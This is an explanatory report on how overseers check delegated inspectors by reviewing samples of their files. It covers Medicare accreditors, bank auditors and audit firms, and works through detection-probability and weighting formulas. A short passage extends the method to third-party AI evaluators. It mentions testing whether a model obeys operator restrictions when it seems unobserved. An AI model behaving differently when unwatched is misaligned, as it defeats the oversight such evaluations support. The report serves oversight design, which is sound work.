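# Sample-based file review as a check on delegated inspectors and third-party AI evaluators

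## Who delegates, who is checked, and what a file review is

Sample-based file review is a way of supervising inspectors, auditors and others who check compliance on someone else's behalf. A reviewer selects some of the inspector's completed cases, reads the record of each, and judges whether the inspector did the required work and whether the evidence supports the result. Bank supervisors, audit regulators and financial regulators all use some version of it. They need it because governments leave a lot of checking to private bodies, and then seldom see the hospital, the accounts or the product themselves.

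### The overseer, the intermediary and the subject

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) add a third party, the intermediary, to the usual picture of regulation, in which one party makes a rule and another must obey it. The overseer is the body that delegates the checking and answers for its quality. The intermediary is the organisation that does the checking, and the subject is the person, firm, product or system it checks.

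In the United States, for example, hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions to take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, normally relies on state agencies to inspect hospitals. A hospital can instead seek accreditation from a private organisation whose programme CMS has approved. If the hospital is accredited, CMS by statute "deems" it to meet the conditions. CMS is the overseer, the accreditor is the intermediary and the hospital is the subject.

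One such accreditor is the Joint Commission. CMS (2025) approved its hospital programme until July 2030 after reviewing its policies, finances, surveyor training and complaint handling, and watching its surveyors inspect one hospital. The Joint Commission changed several procedures as a result; for instance, its fire-safety surveyors now inspect all smoke and fire barriers. In return for approval, it must survey every hospital it accredits, unannounced, at least once every 36 months. Such approval rests mostly on the accreditor's procedures. It gives CMS little evidence about how carefully a given team worked at a given hospital two years later. A second look at individual cases can supply that evidence.

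One reason to delegate is the number of inspections. CMS (2026) counted nine approved accreditors in a memorandum to state agencies, and CMS (2026) reported in a fact sheet that they conduct more than 9,000 surveys of healthcare providers a year. State agencies would otherwise have to staff those visits. Delegation also shifts the cost to the facilities, which accreditors typically charge a fee.

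Expertise is another reason. Abbott and his co-authors list it, along with monitoring and building trust, among the main things intermediaries supply. In a companion article, *Introducing regulatory intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal add that intermediaries bring their own authority and legitimacy. For years, CMS required anyone who inspected psychiatric services in psychiatric hospitals to have long specialist experience. Few state agencies had such people, so a contractor with trained psychiatric surveyors had to help.

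The arrangement also has drawbacks, and CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a regulation that takes effect in June 2027, is largely an attempt to address them. Accreditors earn their income from the hospitals they judge. The regulation restricts the consulting that some accreditors also sell to those hospitals, including mock surveys that rehearse the real one. CMS also has weak control over accreditors. State agencies inspect under contract on CMS's terms, but accreditors are not CMS's agents. CMS neither hires nor pays them, yet it accepts their findings as equivalent to a state agency's and answers for their work. It describes the power to withdraw a hospital's deemed status as one of the few tools it has. Congress oversees CMS in turn and receives a yearly report from it on how the accreditors perform.

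### Missed violations, bad work and failed reviews

Three different things can go wrong in this chain, and people who complain that "the inspectors failed" often run them together.

The subject may break a rule and the intermediary may miss it. Medicare's definition of a miss applies when state surveyors reinspect an accredited hospital and cite a "condition-level" deficiency, meaning one serious enough to limit the hospital's capacity to give adequate care or to endanger patients. CMS counts the deficiency as missed if the accreditor cited nothing comparable and it is reasonable to conclude that the problem already existed when the accreditor visited. The timing matters because hospitals change, and a ward that was short of nurses in May may have had enough in March. In the 2019 fiscal year, state teams found at least one missed deficiency at 42 per cent of the accredited hospitals they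 reinspected.

The intermediary may also skip or falsify its own work, whatever the state of the hospital. Between June 2018 and August 2019, CMS had state surveyors accompany accreditors' teams on 30 surveys in 17 states. Some teams kept to a strict timetable for each part of the survey even when a finding called for further investigation, and some relied on yes-or-no checklists where state surveyors would have investigated. Not every accreditor covered a facility's off-site locations consistently. CMS also noted that teams may have accepted a facility's spoken assurance as proof of compliance, without checking the ward or a document. These are all forms of skipped work. The pilot's listed findings do not include falsification, in which a surveyor records an inspection that never took place, but a surveyor would be unlikely to attempt that while being observed.

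Finally, the overseer may review the intermediary and fail to notice a missed violation or bad work. The bad case may not have been in the sample, or a reviewer may have examined it and seen nothing wrong. Reviewers can also fault acceptable work. One accreditor told CMS that observers had marked it down for departing from their own professional preferences, even though no federal requirement supported the criticism. CMS agreed that preferences should not affect the ratings, and accreditors can ask it to reconsider a finding.

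The accuracy of an intermediary's conclusion is a separate question from the quality of its work. Suppose a surveyor asks a hospital pharmacist whether staff lock the controlled drugs at night, writes down "yes", and moves on. If the staff do lock them, the surveyor's conclusion is correct, but nothing in the record supports it, and the same habit could produce a false conclusion at another hospital. Suppose another surveyor draws a fair sample of patient records, reads each carefully, and finds no unauthorised use of restraints because the hospital's two bad cases fell outside the sample. Her conclusion is wrong even though she worked properly. CMS allowed for both possibilities when it proposed to plot accreditors' performance on a four-box grid, with agreement between the two surveys' findings on one axis and the quality of the survey process on the other.

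An overseer that looks only for wrong conclusions will therefore pass the surveyor who took the pharmacist's word and may penalise the one who read the records. Checking only the surveyors' work will reverse those judgements, but the overseer may then never learn that unauthorised restraint went on in an accredited hospital.

### What a file review is, and how bank examiners do one

A file records the evidence, tests, judgements and conclusion from one piece of the intermediary's work. In a file review, a second person reads the file, without going back to the subject, to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the intermediary followed its rules.

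Three other methods test an intermediary. Reinspection repeats the check on the same subject, as when a Medicare state team does its own full survey within 60 days of the accreditor's, without knowing what the accreditor found. In direct observation, the overseer's staff watch the intermediary do the check in person. A planted test gives the intermediary a case whose faults the overseer knows, to see whether the intermediary finds them.

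Medicare has relied on reinspection to validate accreditors' surveys and is now moving to direct observation, which will be its only routine validation method under the 2026 regulation. Banking offers a clearer example of file review. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations in the United States. Each of these banks has auditors who test its controls and accounts and keep "work papers" recording what they tested, saw and concluded. The OCC still conducts its own examination, but how much its examiners check themselves depends partly on how far it decides to rely on the auditors.

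OCC's *Internal and External Audits* (2016), a handbook for examiners, requires them to read a sample of the internal auditors' work papers in every supervisory cycle. Internal auditors work for the bank, either as employees or as an outside firm under contract. The sample should span the bank's activities and the ratings the auditors gave, and should preferably come from areas that are high-risk, troubled, new, or growing or shrinking fast. Examiners assess whether the audit was broad enough to test the bank's controls and whether the papers support the conclusions. The handbook says examiners should not perform the audit procedures themselves, which limits this check to file review.

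Examiners check external auditors, the independent accountants who report on a bank's financial statements, less closely. The OCC says that its review of their work is not an "audit of the auditors", and examiners generally open their papers only when something prompts them to, such as a sudden change of auditor, an unexpected swing in the bank's results, doubt about the auditor's independence, or serious problems in the internal audit. Even then, the examiner should first talk to the bank and the auditor, which may settle the matter. Any request should be for specific papers and give reasons. The handbook suggests also requesting the auditor's planning documents, including those that explain how the auditor chose its own sample.

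Reading the auditor's papers is the first of three steps, and examiners take the other two only as needed. If the papers in an important area are deficient or do not support the auditor's conclusions, examiners consider expanded procedures, a more detailed examination of the audit programme. If serious doubts remain about the audit or the bank's controls, they consider verification, which means testing whether assets and liabilities exist and whether the bank has recorded them properly. Verification is mandatory in some situations, such as when key accounts are chronically out of balance or management tries to restrict access to records. A clean opinion from the external auditor does not rule it out. The OCC may have the bank or an outside firm do this testing, and it describes verification as rare.

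One firm often audits several banks in the same area, and examiners can then read its audit papers for all of them in a single centralised review. The OCC warns examiners against treating the outcome as a blanket endorsement of the firm. Examiners must still judge the quality of the firm's work for each bank.

### Samples, frames and readers

An overseer that cannot read every file can select files at random or by risk. In a random sample, every file has a known probability of selection, so the reviewer can use the sample to make estimates about the unread files. In a risk-based sample, the overseer picks files where it expects problems. This may find more failures per file, but the failure rate in the sample cannot be used to estimate the rate among the remaining files. The OCC's instructions lean towards risk-based selection but also ask for some spread across the bank.

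Either kind of sample comes from a list, which statisticians call the sampling frame. A file missing from the list cannot enter the sample, and this danger is greatest when the intermediary supplies the list. For its trial of direct observation, CMS drew its sample from schedules that the accreditors sent a month ahead. Surveys were often rescheduled or cancelled in the last day or two, sometimes because the schedule contained mistakes. With finished files, an accreditor could similarly leave an embarrassing survey off its list, by accident or on purpose.

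Reviewer sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer recognises a failure in a sampled file that contains one. If ten files each rest on an unsupported conclusion and the reviewer flags seven, her sensitivity on those files is 70 per cent. Sensitivity depends on the reviewer's training, the time she has and the kind of failure. A missing test is easier to spot than a convincingly fabricated one because it leaves a visible gap in the file.

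### Other systems with the same structure

Besides Medicare accreditation, two systems have a long history of reviewing delegated checks. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US markets, largely by reading parts of selected audit files. OCC examiners of a publicly held bank obtain the PCAOB's report on that bank's auditor before they decide the scope of their own work. In Australian financial advice, licensed firms must supervise the advisers who act under their licences, and both the firms and the national regulator read samples of the advisers' client files.

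Third-party AI evaluators, a newer kind of intermediary, are organisations outside the company that built an AI system. An evaluator obtains access to the system, gives it tasks, and scores the results. It might test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, or whether the model follows its operator's restrictions when nobody seems to be watching. A developer may rely on the evaluator's reported conclusion when deciding whether to release the model, and a government may rely on it when deciding whether to intervene. Who oversees the evaluator is less settled than in Medicare. It could be the developer that commissions the work, a public authority, or a body that accredits evaluators.

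Third-party AI evaluators can fail in much the same ways as delegated inspectors. An evaluator may miss a dangerous capability, run fewer tests than its report describes, or fail to notice that a broken software tool kept the model from having a fair chance at the task. If the model would have failed even with a working tool, the evaluator's conclusion is correct, but the test is no evidence for it. An outsider usually cannot distinguish these cases from the report alone. The file might make this possible, since a test run can leave a full transcript of what the model produced and which tools it used, but reviewing evaluators' files is still mostly a proposal.

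## How many files must be read to find a failure

An overseer needs to read far fewer files to learn whether an intermediary fails at all than to learn how often it fails or whether it fails more often than a competitor. If 5 per cent of an accreditor's files contain a failure, a careful reviewer who reads 59 of them at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding one. To estimate the rate to within two percentage points, she would have to read more than 450. To show that a second accreditor fails twice as often, she would need over 400 files from each.

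### Finding at least one failure

Treaty inspectors, like other overseers, have limited time and money, and sometimes the treaty restricts what they may check. Avenhaus and Canty say the obvious purpose of the inspectors' samples is to detect illegal behaviour with some acceptable probability. In a file review, the detection probability is the chance that the reviewer finds at least one failure if failures occur at a stated rate.

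Suppose a share p of the files contain a failure, and the reviewer recognises a share s of the failures she reads. A file drawn at random produces a finding only if it contains a failure and she notices it, which has probability ps. It produces nothing with probability 1 − ps. If she reads n files and the results are independent, all of them produce nothing with probability (1 − ps)^n. The detection probability is therefore

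1 − (1 − ps)^n

To find the sample size for a detection probability C, set the formula equal to C and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ps), rounded up.

The table gives the number of files for a 95 per cent detection probability.

| Share of files with a failure | Reviewer recognises every failure | Reviewer recognises 70% | Reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 20 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 59 |
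| 5% | 59 | 85 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 598 |

Finding a rare failure takes many files, and a reviewer who misses half the failures in the files she reads roughly doubles the number needed. Because the formula depends only on the product of p, the failure rate, and s, the share of failures the reviewer catches, an overseer cannot tell from the number of findings alone whether failures are rare or its reviewer is missing them.

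Other inspection systems make the same allowance for imperfect checks. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* describes nuclear safeguards sampling plans that combine the probability of selecting a defective item with the probability of identifying the defect. The international standard for sampling plant shipments, IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), lists "efficacy of detection" as a parameter. The detection probability inspectors achieve can still differ from the planned one, and *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* estimates what they achieve with realistic measurement error.

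An overseer can estimate s by planting files with known faults among the real ones. The estimate will be rough. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted faults, her sensitivity to faults of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent.

The formula also assumes that she is equally likely to recognise every failure, independently of the others. Suppose instead that an accreditor fails in only one way, such as by skilful fabrication, and there is an even chance that she cannot recognise it. Her average sensitivity is 50 per cent, so the table gives 119 files for a 5 per cent failure rate. But the detection probability cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many files she reads. Adding a second reviewer with different training would help more than reading another hundred files.

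### What a clean sample rules out

Reviewers often find no failures, and the same formula can then be used to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. With perfect sensitivity, a sample of n files comes back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean sample 5 per cent of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the solution is about p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

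Sixty clean files rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above roughly 5 per cent, but they do not show that the rate is zero. If the reviewer recognises only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 10 per cent, because the overseer must divide it by the share of failures the reviewer recognises. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of clean files is inaccurate for very small samples. For eight clean files it gives 37.5 per cent, while the exact answer is 31 per cent.

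All of this requires a random sample, or one whose results the overseer has weighted by each file's chance of selection.

### Small populations and the safeguards formula

The formulas so far treat the supply of files as unlimited. In a small population, each good file the reviewer removes makes the next one more likely to be bad. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this, so NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a plant-inspection manual, uses it for small lots and simpler distributions for large ones.

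Take an accreditor with 200 files, of which 10 are bad. The first file drawn is sound with probability 190/200, the second with probability 189/199 if the first was sound, and so on. In general, if D of N files are bad, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. After 50 files the chance of having met no bad one is 5.2 per cent, and after 51 it is 4.9 per cent. The reviewer therefore needs 51 files, compared with 59 from an unlimited supply with the same failure rate. If she recognises only half of the failures, she needs a little over 100.

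The saving from sampling disappears when very few files are bad. If one file in 12 is bad, reading 11 of them gives a 92 per cent chance of including it, so a reviewer who wants 95 per cent must read all 12. Even then, if her sensitivity is 70 per cent, her detection probability is only 70 per cent, and she cannot raise it by adding files to the sample.

Nuclear inspectors use an approximation that is simple enough for a pocket calculator. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states have not diverted nuclear material, and a technical manual from IAEA (1982) gives the sample size as

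n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and d is the number of items someone would have to falsify to obtain a given amount of material. If the inspector checks n of the N items, the probability of missing a given falsified item is 1 − n/N, and the probability of missing all d is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

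In one of the manual's examples, a plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium in each. To divert 1,500 kilograms, someone would have to empty 75 containers. With β at 5 per cent, the inspector must check 470 of the containers. For 10 bad files in 200, the formula gives 52, one more than the exact answer. The manual has a closer version, which multiplies (1 − β^(1/d)) by N − (d − 1)/2 instead of N and gives 51. The simple formula errs towards too large a sample. But when an overseer uses it in reverse, to calculate the detection probability of a sample already drawn, it can greatly understate that probability.

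Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the agency's target as finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. An overseer of accreditors has no such natural threshold, so it must decide how many bad files it is willing to leave undetected, which sets d. It must also decide whether to treat files as interchangeable. The agency's formula assumes that items hold equal amounts. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where the amounts vary, which makes both the number of items a diverter must falsify and the sample size the inspector needs random. Files can vary much more than containers of uranium; for example, one careless survey of a large hospital may put more patients at risk than ten careless surveys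 of small clinics.

An intermediary could also spread its failures over different kinds of work. The manual covers the equivalent problem using the example of a plant whose material falls into seven groups. The inspector sizes each group's sample as though all 1,500 kilograms had been taken from that group, which requires 994 items in total. In one scenario, the diverter takes 600 kilograms from each of the two largest groups and the rest from three others. The inspector then has a 30 per cent chance of missing the diversion in each of the two largest groups, but only a 4.4 per cent chance of missing it in all five. The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the diverter chooses where to hide the falsifications and the inspector chooses the samples to match. The resulting sample sizes are nearly the same, with 479 items instead of 470 in the first group.

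### Medicare's samples, and what happens when they are divided

The safeguards result applies only to whether anything is missing anywhere in the plant. An overseer with several intermediaries usually wants a verdict on each, so it must divide its sample among them. Medicare's reinspections show how much this weakens the check, and the same arithmetic applies to file reviews.

CMS's *FY 2020 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2021) covers 315 reinspections from fiscal 2019. That was the last full year of the old programme, because the pandemic reduced the next year's sample and CMS has since suspended these surveys. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) covers fiscal 2021. The last column of the table below applies the detection formula to the 2019 counts. It assumes that accreditors missed a serious deficiency on 5 per cent of their surveys and that state teams recognise every miss.

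| Type of facility | Reinspected, of all accredited | Share of accredited facilities | Share of the year's accreditation surveys | Chance of finding at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 of 3,332 | 3% | 7% | 99% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 of 466 | 4% | 9% | 64% |
| Critical access (small rural) hospitals | 13 of 449 | 3% | 9% | 49% |
| Home health agencies | 84 of 4,034 | 2% | 5% | 99% |
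| Hospices | 32 of 2,458 | 1% | 3% | 81% |
| Ambulatory surgery centres | 67 of 1,803 | 4% | 8% | 97% |

The percentage of facilities in a sample is a poor guide to its chance of finding a failure. CMS reinspected 3 per cent of ordinary hospitals and 3 per cent of critical access hospitals, but the detection probability is 99 per cent for the first group and 49 per cent for the second. Unless the sample covers a large part of the population, that probability depends mainly on the number of cases reviewed. An overseer required to "review 3 per cent of files" will therefore check large intermediaries well and small ones badly.

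If the failure rate across the sector were 5 per cent, the 32 hospice surveys would have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. But the surveys were split among hospices accredited by three organisations, with 13 for the Joint Commission, 11 for the Community Health Accreditation Partner and 8 for the Accreditation Commission for Health Care. At the same failure rate, the chances of finding a failure for each accreditor fall to 49, 43 and 34 per cent respectively. To have a 95 per cent chance for each, CMS would have needed to reinspect 59 of each accreditor's hospices, or 177 in all, which is more than half the number of reinspections it carried out that year across all types of facility.

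Results from samples this small vary widely by chance. CMS reported that the Accreditation Commission for Health Care missed serious deficiencies in none of its eight reinspected hospice surveys in fiscal 2018 and in two of eight in fiscal 2019, so its published failure rate rose from 0 to 25 per cent. Its work may not have changed, because an accreditor with a steady failure rate of 12.5 per cent would have no failures in eight surveys about one year in three, and two or more about one year in four.

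CMS tries to reinspect at least five surveys a year in each accreditor's programme and publishes no rate for programmes with fewer. If 5 per cent of surveys are failures, a sample of five has only a 23 per cent chance of including at least one. Pooling the three years of results that CMS publishes side by side improves the chance. The Accreditation Commission had 19 hospice reinspections between fiscal 2017 and 2019, enough for a 62 per cent chance of finding a failure at the same rate. But an overseer that pools three years must assume that the accreditor worked to the same standard throughout, and it learns of a decline late.

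### Estimating a rate and comparing two intermediaries

One failure proves that failures exist but gives little idea how common they are. To estimate the rate from a reasonably large random sample, the usual 95 per cent interval is the observed rate p plus or minus

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In fiscal 2019, 42 of 99 reinspected hospitals (42 per cent) had a missed deficiency, which gives an interval from about 33 to 52 per cent. The year before, it was 50 of 107, or 47 per cent, and CMS reported the change as a decrease of 5 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way, so the decrease could easily be chance. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, an overseer must review four times as many cases to halve it.

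Comparisons need even more cases because both rates are uncertain. Let one intermediary's true rate be p₁ and the other's p₂. The number of cases the overseer needs from each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, meaning the overseer will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The overseer needs about 80 cases from each intermediary to tell a rate of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent, and about 290 to tell 20 per cent from 30 per cent.

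The miss rate is the share of failures found by the second review that the first checker missed, so a reinspection counts toward it only if the state team finds a serious deficiency. In fiscal 2019, state teams found serious deficiencies at 6 of the 32 hospices. At that rate, CMS would have to reinspect about 430 hospices per accreditor to find 80 with serious deficiencies. For hospitals, where 48 of 99 surveys found serious deficiencies, about 165 reinspections per accreditor would be enough.

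Very large differences show up in smaller samples. In fiscal 2018, state teams found missed deficiencies on all nine of the Healthcare Facilities Accreditation Program hospital surveys they checked, but on only 5 of 19 from another accreditor, DNV GL-Healthcare. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap that wide. The following year, however, CMS reinspected only three of the programme's hospitals and, under its rule of five, published no rate for it.

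### Several items from one engagement

An overseer can make a sample look larger by counting items within each case. At the 48 hospitals with serious deficiencies, state teams made 129 citations, and accreditors had missed 72 of the problems. These citations are not 129 independent tests, because a hurried survey team may miss three problems at the same hospital for the same reason. The second and third misses then add little evidence about the accreditor's other teams.

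Statisticians call this clustering. If a sample has m items from each engagement (one commissioned audit, survey or evaluation), its effective size is about

number of items / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the items within an engagement are, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical ones. The hospitals averaged 2.7 citations each. If ρ were 0.5, the 129 citations would carry as much information as about 70 independent ones.

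CMS's older disparity rate avoids the problem by counting surveys. As CMS explains in its 2026 regulation, one missed serious deficiency makes the whole survey disparate. But this means an accreditor's rate depends partly on how many serious deficiencies its hospitals have. If an accreditor has a 20 per cent chance of missing each one, 20 per cent of its surveys will be disparate at hospitals with one serious deficiency, and 67 per cent at hospitals with five.

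When engagements contain many items, such as patient records or the transcripts of an AI system's test runs, reviewers often sample in two stages. They first draw engagements and then draw items within each. If a share P of engagements are faulty, a share q of the items in a faulty engagement show the fault, and the reviewer reads k items from each of m engagements, her detection probability is about

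1 − [1 − P(1 − (1 − qs)^k)]^m

The inner part, 1 − (1 − qs)^k, is the chance that she notices the fault once she has opened a faulty engagement, and the rest of the formula accounts for the chance that she opens one.

Suppose that one engagement in ten is faulty, that one item in five from a faulty engagement shows the fault, and that the reviewer always recognises it. She has time to read 120 items. If she reads one item from each of 120 engagements, her chance of finding at least one faulty engagement is 91 per cent. The chance is 89 per cent with two items from each of 60 engagements, 67 per cent with ten from each of 12, and 46 per cent with 20 from each of six. Since every engagement takes time to open and understand, reading two items from each of 60 may well be the best use of her time.

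If someone had to rely on one particular engagement, the reviewer would take a larger sample from it rather than a thin sample across many. A hospital board cannot learn whether its own survey was sound from a thin sample of other hospitals' surveys. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that shows in one item in five, the reviewer would need 14 items from the board's own survey.

### When the reviewer raises false alarms

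The calculations so far assume that every finding is genuine, but real reviewers also flag sound files. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound files. If she reads 59 files from an accreditor with no failures, she has a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one. She would have the same chance of finding a real failure if 5 per cent of the files were failures, so knowing only that she flagged something tells the overseer almost nothing.

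The probability that a flagged file really contains a failure is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where f is the share of sound files she flags. With a failure rate of 5 per cent, a sensitivity of 70 per cent and false alarms on 5 per cent of sound files, it is 42 per cent, and most of her findings are wrong. If she cuts false alarms to 1 per cent, it rises to 79 per cent.

Medicare's reinspections can produce false alarms even if the state team makes no errors, because a hospital may have deteriorated since the accreditor's visit. CMS cautions that the disparity rate does not measure only an accreditor's performance and that a high rate does not necessarily mean the accreditor's work was unsatisfactory.

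The safeguards manual sets two error rates for tests that rely on measurement: β for missing a diversion, as before, and a significance level, α, for raising an alarm when nothing is missing. For its simplest checks, where a falsified item is obvious, it calculates sample sizes by counting a single defect as detection, which keeps samples as small as possible. An overseer of accreditors can seldom rely on failures being that obvious.

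The overseer can have a second reviewer confirm each finding. Suppose 5 per cent of files contain failures, and each reviewer recognises 70 per cent of failures, wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound files, and errs independently of the other. Then 91 per cent of the findings they agree on are genuine. But they both recognise only 49 per cent of the failures, so the overseer needs 121 files to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with 85 files for a single reviewer. Two people with the same training will often make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer will eliminate fewer false findings in practice.

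The overseer can instead act only on two or more findings. If the reviewer catches every failure, this raises the sample needed for a 5 per cent failure rate from 59 files to 93. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound files, an accreditor whose files are all sound has a 24 per cent chance of failing the review, compared with 45 per cent when one finding in 59 files is enough to fail.

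The overseer can also read files in two rounds. An audit-sampling standard from ISO (2022), the international standards body, sets the sizes of the first and second samples to minimize the expected total number of files read. The overseer can decide quickly on very good and very bad intermediaries and read the second sample only for those in between.

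## Choosing files at random or by risk

Many overseers want both to catch failures and to learn how common they are, so they choose most files by risk and a few at random. They can estimate the failure rate from this mixed sample only if they know how likely each file was to be chosen.

### What each kind of sample can support

Suppose an accreditor has 1,000 files and the overseer flags 100 of them as risky, perhaps because the hospitals are new or have drawn complaints. Of the flagged files, 20 per cent contain a failure, compared with 2 per cent of the other 900. That makes 20 failures among the flagged files and 18 among the rest, a total of 38, or 3.8 per cent of all files. The reviewer recognises every failure in the files they read but has time for only 50.

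If she draws them at random from all 1,000 files, she can expect to find 1.9 failures, compared with 10 if she draws only from the flagged files. An overseer looking for bad surveys to correct will therefore prefer the flagged files. But 18 of the 38 failures are in unflagged files, so she would miss them even if she read all 100 flagged files every year.

She also cannot use her 10 failures in 50 files to estimate the accreditor's overall failure rate. Twenty per cent is a fair estimate for the flagged files, but applying it to all 1,000 files would predict 200 failures, more than five times the real number. A random sample would let her estimate the rate for all the files, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. If she found two failures in it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per cent.

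The advantage of reading flagged files also depends on how well the flag predicts failure. If flagged files failed no more often than the others, reading 50 of them would turn up the same 1.9 failures as a random sample. In Australian financial advice, for example, advisers picked at random and advisers picked for their risk failed at similar rates. An overseer that reads only flagged files cannot discover that its flag is useless, because it has no unflagged files to compare them with.

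The reviewer can correct for this by sampling both groups, which statisticians call strata, and weighting the results. Suppose she now has time for 100 files and draws 50 from each group. She can expect 10 failures among the flagged files and one among the rest. Her raw rate of 11 in 100 is not the failure rate for either group or for all the files. But each flagged file had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so she counts each failure there as two. Each unflagged file had a 1 in 18 chance, so she counts a failure there as 18. Her estimate is 10 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 38 failures, or 3.8 per cent of all the files.

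In general, if πᵢ is the probability that file i enters the sample, the estimate is

number of failures = sum of 1/πᵢ over the sampled files that contain a failure

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It gives the right answer on average, as long as every file had some chance of selection and the overseer knows what that chance was.

### Whether intermediaries can predict the choice

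Risk-based selection has a further weakness if the intermediary can predict it. Suppose the accreditor works out which hospitals its overseer flags, sends its best surveyors there and hurries through the rest. The failure rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent in the flagged files and rises from 2 to 4 per cent in the others. Total failures rise from 38 to 46, but an overseer that reads only flagged files will see the failure rate halve.

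This argument assumes that intermediaries know the criteria. Audit firms know a good deal about them. According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, a firm cannot limit or influence which audits the inspectors select. But the board also publishes which parts of an audit its inspectors examine most often. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) puts revenue first, examined in 42 of 64 audits. Inspectors examined revenue in 49 audits in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), 43 in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and 51 in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). Revenue also came first at all four firms in the two previous years. Audit firms have sometimes had leaked inspection lists, but even without one, an auditor can guess that inspectors will probably look at revenue.

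Keeping selection criteria secret helps only partly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, also reviews companies' filings itself. It withholds most of its selection criteria to protect the integrity of those reviews, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025). But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the reviews, lists several risk factors the SEC must consider, including a material restatement of results, an unusually volatile share price and a very large market value. A company can check itself against those factors in a few minutes.

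To game risk-based selection, the intermediary must also know the criteria before it finishes its work. An accreditor can't prepare for a complaint that arrives after it has left the hospital, so complaints like this are harder to game than a hospital's size or age. The intermediary must also be able to save money by working less carefully on some files than on others, which is difficult if the same staff follow the same procedures everywhere. Even if it does shift effort toward the files most likely to be reviewed, this may be partly what the overseer wants, since a careless survey may do the most harm at the riskiest hospitals.

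With even a small random sample, an accreditor cannot be certain that a file will go unreviewed. If the overseer draws 10 of the 1,000 files at random, each file has a 1 per cent chance of review, so the accreditor gains from careless work only if it saves more than a hundredth of the penalty it expects if caught. This assumes that careless work always leaves a failure the reviewer can recognise. If it does so only one time in five, the penalty must be 500 times the saving, rather than 100 times, to remove the gain.

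### A random core with a risk-based layer

In a mixed design, the overseer first fixes the list of files and the rule for flagging them. It then draws a random sample from the whole list, adds a set of flagged files, and records each file's probability of selection before anyone starts reading.

Some files can enter the sample by either route. If the overseer draws 50 of the 1,000 files for the core and, separately, 50 of the 100 flagged files, a flagged file is left out only if neither draw selects it. Its probability of selection is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5 per cent, while an unflagged file's is 5 per cent. Weighted by the inverse of these probabilities, a failure in a flagged file counts as about 1.9 failures and one in an unflagged file as 20.

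The table shows what a reviewer can expect from 100 files in the earlier example, depending on how she divides them between separate samples of flagged and unflagged files. The margins of error are approximate because she will find so few failures among the unflagged files.

| Files read | Expected failures found | 95% margin of error on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random from the whole list | 3.8 | 3.6 points |
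| 20 flagged, 80 unflagged | 5.6 | 3.1 points |
| 50 flagged, 50 unflagged | 11 | 3.5 points |
| 80 flagged, 20 unflagged | 16.4 | 5.5 points |
| 100 flagged | 20 | no estimate possible |

With an even split, the reviewer finds almost three times as many failures as in a purely random sample and estimates the overall rate just as well. If the sample includes only 20 unflagged files, each represents 45 files, so a single failure among them adds 4.5 percentage points to the estimate. All these margins are wide compared with a true rate of 3.8 per cent.

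Experienced examiners often want to pick some files by judgement, and the design can allow for this. If they choose 40 files by hand and then draw 60 at random from the other 960, each random file counts for 16 and each hand-picked file counts only for itself. The estimate remains sound however odd the examiners' choices were, as long as the overseer keeps track of which files were picked by hand and which were drawn at random.

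### How the PCAOB combines the two

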